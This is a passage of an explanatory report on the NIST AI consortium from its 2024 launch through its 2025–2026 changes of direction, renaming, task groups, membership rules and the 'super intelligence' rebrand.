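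The worry about industry's influence was more common. The research institute Data & Society argued in its *Response to RFI Related to NIST’s Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (2024) that civil society and communities that had historically suffered harm had to be included in agreeing on safety practices. Participants in the September session wanted the discussion to include smaller companies and organisations as well as large technology firms. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) raises the danger of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to hold to account. It also points out that institutes without regulatory powers are better placed to work closely with companies. NIST has no such powers, but a company that helps to write a voluntary standard can still steer it towards tests that its own models pass.

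Every member paid the same fee and signed the same contract, so a company could not buy more influence. NIST made the final decisions, and no member could own the resulting inventions. These terms helped prevent companies from using the consortium to gain a formal advantage.

They do much less about informal influence. A company with hundreds of safety researchers can send someone to every meeting, and it controls the models that everyone else wants to study. The charity in the example has one researcher for half a day a week. People without an organisation could not join, which excluded many of the people Data & Society wanted NIST to hear. Paying small non-profits for their time would have helped, and participants in the September session proposed something similar, incentives for civil society to report harms from AI. A CRADA could not provide such payments, so NIST would have needed a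 separate grant programme.

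## What was launched in February 2024, and what has become of it?

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo launched the consortium on 8 February 2024, with more than 200 members drawn from the 600 or so organisations that had sent letters. The announcement by the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, set priorities that matched the five working groups. Raimondo said President Biden had set two goals, to establish safety standards and to "protect our innovation ecosystem". The Trump administration later gave innovation far more weight.

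The department also called the consortium the largest collection of testing and evaluation teams to date, which was a generous description. Many members tested AI systems, but others were law firms and trade associations, and one was the New York Public Library.

### Who joined

The inaugural list from NIST has about 225 entries, including one organisation that appears twice.

| Type of member | Examples |
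|---|---|
| AI developers | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Chip makers | AMD, Intel, NVIDIA, Qualcomm |
| AI safety research groups | Apollo Research, Center for AI Safety, METR, Redwood Research |
| Banks and payment companies | Bank of America, Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard, Visa |
| Other companies that use AI | BP, Deere & Company, Kaiser Permanente, Pfizer |
| Universities | Cornell, Johns Hopkins, Princeton, Wichita State |
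| Civil-society groups | Electronic Privacy Information Center, National Fair Housing Alliance, Queer in AI, UnidosUS |
| Government bodies | California Department of Technology, Kansas Office of Information Technology Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services |

The workshop panel had included nobody from a commercial AI developer, but most of the leading American developers joined the consortium. Elon Musk's xAI is not on the list. All three panellists' organisations also joined: the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Allen Institute for AI and Carnegie Mellon University. Nearly 40 of the entries are universities or their research centres.

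Several members, including Data & Society and the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, specialised in how people and AI systems affect one another, although no working group was devoted to that subject. The department had said that state and local governments were taking part, but the list includes no city or county, only the two state agencies.

NIST listed five members as "provisional": the AFL-CIO Technology Institute (which belongs to the main American trade union federation), the Coalition for Health AI, Lucid Privacy Group, Stability AI and Thomson Reuters. The list did not explain the term. They may simply have had paperwork to finish.

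### What the members produced in 2024

The fullest public account of the consortium's first year is NIST's description of the first in-person plenary, a meeting of the whole membership at the University of Maryland in December 2024. NIST gave the date as Saturday, 7 December, but the auditing firm BABL AI, whose consultant Borhane Blili-Hamelin took part, gave it as Tuesday, 3 December, which seems more likely. NIST said the consortium had more than 290 members by then.

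Members presented findings on a voluntary template that organisations could use to report how they manage the risks of generative AI. The template accompanied NIST's profile of the AI RMF for generative AI. A shared template is useful because two companies can both say they follow the profile but mean different things. If both describe their tests and results under the same headings, an outsider can at least compare their answers.

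A second project looked at how to test whether a general-purpose model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. It covered the model's capabilities, how people might misuse them, and the design of the tests. These subjects need separate treatment because a model can score well on a chemistry exam and still be little help to someone who has no laboratory or can't carry out the steps.

The members also assessed safeguards for models that customers use over the internet without receiving a copy. This arrangement lets the developer refuse requests or close accounts, and the project considered how well such protections could withstand deliberate misuse.

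This was a respectable but preliminary start for ten months of largely unpaid work. NIST spoke of "key findings", "paths" and "next steps", but did not link the account to a finished standard or test. It also did not mention any results from the synthetic content group.

It is hard to judge the rest of the year's work from outside. FedScoop complained in 2026, in *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, that it had been unclear what the consortium was doing because NIST had not shared records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments. This is slightly overstated, since NIST did publish the plenary summary. But the journalist Todd Feathers had to file a freedom of information request for the agendas and minutes in April 2024 (Feathers 2024, *AISIC meeting minutes and agendas*). NIST eventually released some documents to him.

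### The change of direction in 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 and, on 23 January 2025, replaced it with Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The consortium thus lost the main source of its priorities and deadlines, although its members' contracts had four years left.

In March NIST sent partners of the AI Safety Institute a new agreement, according to a WIRED report also published by EMEA Tribune as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, and had dropped the development of tools for authenticating content and labelling synthetic content. It now asked members to prioritise "reducing ideological bias".

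These changes altered what NIST asked members to contribute, though members could still use the word "safety". This arguably mattered more than a ban on the word would have, because an expert in fairness could no longer point to a line in the agreement that called for the work. The new priority was also awkward for a measurement agency. People with different politics will disagree about which of a chatbot's answers are biased, so any test has to start from somebody's view of a neutral answer. By April, Whitford (2025), in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, was reporting questions about how Republican priorities might shape NIST's evaluations, given the agency's long-guarded reputation for staying out of politics.

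The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), released on 3 June, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been passed off as national security, and said the centre would be industry's main point of contact in the government for testing AI. It would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and oppose foreign regulation that it considered burdensome to American companies. The statement did not mention the consortium.

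Opinions differed on how much had changed. Carvao (2025), of the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness. Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation was more favourable, describing the change in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* as the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

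Both readings have some merit. The centre kept the institute's most concrete job, the voluntary testing of advanced models, and an interest in the gravest dangers. It gave up the broader idea of safety that had included fairness and the effects of AI on ordinary people. Much of the consortium's civil-society membership worked on those subjects, so the change probably affected the consortium more than the centre's own testers.

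The most important document for the consortium in 2025 was the White House's July AI Action Plan, which recommended that NIST convene an AI consortium to build a new measurement science. NIST had said at the 2024 plenary that it expected to take new applications in 2025. But in March 2026, NIST listed a "re-envisioned" consortium as still to come in slides for its outside advisers (NIST, 2026), and it did not publicly call for new members until that May.

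### A new name and a new purpose

On 29 May 2026, in a Federal Register notice, NIST (2026) renamed the group the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, revised the scope of its research and invited more organisations to apply. NIST cited a 2020 law on AI research, Executive Order 14179 and the Action Plan as the legal and political basis.

In its announcement, NIST said the consortium would continue some earlier work but concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption. It would help build what NIST called an AI evaluation ecosystem, invest in science that uses AI, and promote the use of American AI technology. Craig Burkhardt, NIST's deputy director, said the agency wanted to draw on the wider community's abilities to encourage "more extraordinary AI technological innovations". FedScoop described the change as part of a continuing move away from safety.

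NIST's own wording supports that description. It has used nearly the same sentence to describe the consortium's purpose since NIST's *Federal Register Notice* of November 2023. Members are to establish a measurement science, which will identify reliable techniques and metrics to promote something. What they are meant to promote has changed several times:

| Date | Source of the wording | What the techniques and metrics should promote |
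|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | NIST's first notice | "development and responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI" |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | "the development of AI" |
| May 2026 | NIST's second notice | "the development and use of AI" |
| October 2026 | NIST's application page | "the development of super intelligence (SI)" |

NIST therefore kept the same method but removed the conditions attached to its purpose. A good test is useful whatever its purpose, since a hospital that wants to buy a diagnostic system and a regulator that worries about it both need to know how often it is wrong. But the purpose affects which tests people build first and whether anyone looks for harms that wouldn't deter a buyer.

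### The six task groups

NIST replaced the five working groups with six task groups:

| Task group | Work |
|---|---|
| Testing, Evaluation, Verification and Validation Zero Draft | Tools to determine whether a system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use; early drafts of standards for private standards bodies to develop |
| Annotation for AI Risks & Validity | A tool kit for NIST's existing programme on assessing the risks and impacts of AI |
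| AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods | A ranked account of the gaps and open questions in evaluation |
| Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL) | Ways to deal with misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and attacks on language models |
| AI Documentation Cards | Standard templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests |
| Chemical and Biological Security | Shared methods for measuring risks in these two fields |

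NIST described only the last of these groups as restarting from the consortium's "previous incarnation". That group's subject also best fitted Lutnick's emphasis on demonstrable risks. Red-teaming and synthetic content no longer had their own groups, and no group had "safety" in its title.

The old and new work overlap more than the titles suggest. BENGAL will study how attackers can manipulate language models, which is a large part of red-teaming. The documentation group's templates partly resemble the 2024 reporting template, although they describe AI systems and data rather than an organisation's handling of risk. The second group will help assess AI's impacts, so the consortium still has room for at least some research on what happens when people use these systems.

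BENGAL's survival is the most surprising. The Action Plan had told NIST to remove references to misinformation from the AI RMF, yet two months after showing its advisers that instruction, NIST assigned a task group to find solutions to misinformation. The likely reason is the group's partner, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American spy agencies. NIST wants analysts to be able to use language models with confidence, and they need to know when a model is repeating something false.

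The consortium's original agreement excluded national-security testing of specific models. Separate research groups may now take on work related to national security, according to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), a summary of the notice. NIST alone would decide which eligible members could join these groups, and it would settle the requirements for classified work later. PolicyRisk also listed the authentication of digital content among the consortium's areas of interest, although NIST had cut it from the agreement a year earlier.

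### A stricter agreement

Existing members had to accept the new direction but did not have to reapply. NIST wrote in the notice that it "may" ask them to sign contract amendments, but said in its announcement that they "must" sign them. By late July, NIST had sent draft amendments to all original members whose agreements were still active.

It is unclear whether the $1,000 annual fee has changed. NIST did not mention a fee in its announcement or in its answers to members' questions. PolicyRisk wrote that there was "no cost to join", but a line in a summary is poor evidence that NIST has abolished the fee.

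The rules on publicity became much tighter. The amended agreement contains a short statement that members may make about the consortium, with a blank for the organisation's name. It describes the work on measurement science and adds that NIST does not endorse any product. Members may not go beyond this wording, and NIST warned that it would "take appropriate action" if they did. They may repost official news on social media only if it originally came from NIST. A member that wants to publish an opinion article must send NIST the draft for its press office to review and clear.

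Members could speak much more freely about the consortium in its first year. In one post, BABL AI said it was "proud" of its consultant's part in the 2024 plenary and called the consortium a cornerstone of the government's work with outside organisations. That post would go well beyond the statement members are now permitted to make.

There is a reasonable case for some control, because a company could use its membership to suggest that NIST had approved its chatbot, and a fixed statement prevents that. But a ban on false claims of endorsement would also have prevented it, without stopping members from describing their own experience. Under the current rule, a civil-rights group could presumably still criticise federal AI policy, but it would need NIST's permission to explain publicly why it thought the consortium was neglecting fairness. That may be one reason members have said little in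 public about the new direction.

NIST also requires each organisation to name in its contract everyone who takes part, even informally or for a short time. A new colleague can't contribute until NIST has signed an amendment adding them. This is a bigger burden for a charity that relies on volunteers than for a large company with a legal department. Foreign organisations may still apply, and NIST says it encourages them to, despite the aim of promoting American technology.

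### The expertise NIST now asks for

The changes are clearest in the list of skills NIST wants from applicants. In 2023 the list included AI safety, responsible AI, fairness, red-teaming and socio-technical methods. None of these appears on the application page that NIST updated on 20 October 2026.

NIST still wants much of the other expertise it originally sought, including knowledge of data, measurement, governance, testing and the interpretation of AI systems' behaviour. It also still wants expertise in workforce skills, psychometrics and economic analysis, so the consortium has not become purely technical. A psychologist who measures how well people judge a chatbot's advice could still contribute, but the National Fair Housing Alliance would now have to present its knowledge of discrimination as expertise in governance or testing.

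The list now has "super intelligence" wherever it once had "AI", which leads to entries such as "Super Intelligence Metrology". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced on 29 September that President Trump had ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, explains that the order defines the new term as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, which would include a bank's program for scoring loan applications. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field, so a newcomer might wrongly think the consortium had taken up a far more ambitious subject.

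NIST's general page on AI is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017) and was last modified the day after the order. The consortium's application page still uses the name "NIST AI Consortium", and its form still asks about "AI expertise". According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026), the order exempts old rules, contracts and grants, which may be why the name in members' agreements has survived. Keeping the name may equally be an oversight, since Giella found a similar mixture of old and new terms at other agencies.

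### The consortium at the end of 2026

CAISI changed its name again after the order. By October it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a news report relayed in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). In November the Associated Press reported that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The story, published by PBS News as *AP sources* (2026), raised concerns about the centre's independence. The centre also had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

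The consortium depends less on the centre than it once did on the AI Safety Institute. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which is separate from the centre, runs the programme on risks and impacts that one task group supports, and IARPA is the partner for another group. Still, the March slides presented the consortium as one of the centre's partnerships. Under the original agreement, members also had to wait for NIST to publish their joint results, so if a reluctance to publish spread to the rest of the agency, the public would not see their work.

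In July, NIST expected the consortium's activities to "resume in earnest" in August 2026. That wording implies that they had slowed or stopped, although NIST had described the research as "ongoing" in the notice two months earlier. NIST was still recruiting when it updated the application page in October, but no public report of a task-group meeting or result since August has been found. On that page, NIST promises members a complete list of the consortium's activities, with their goals and outcomes.
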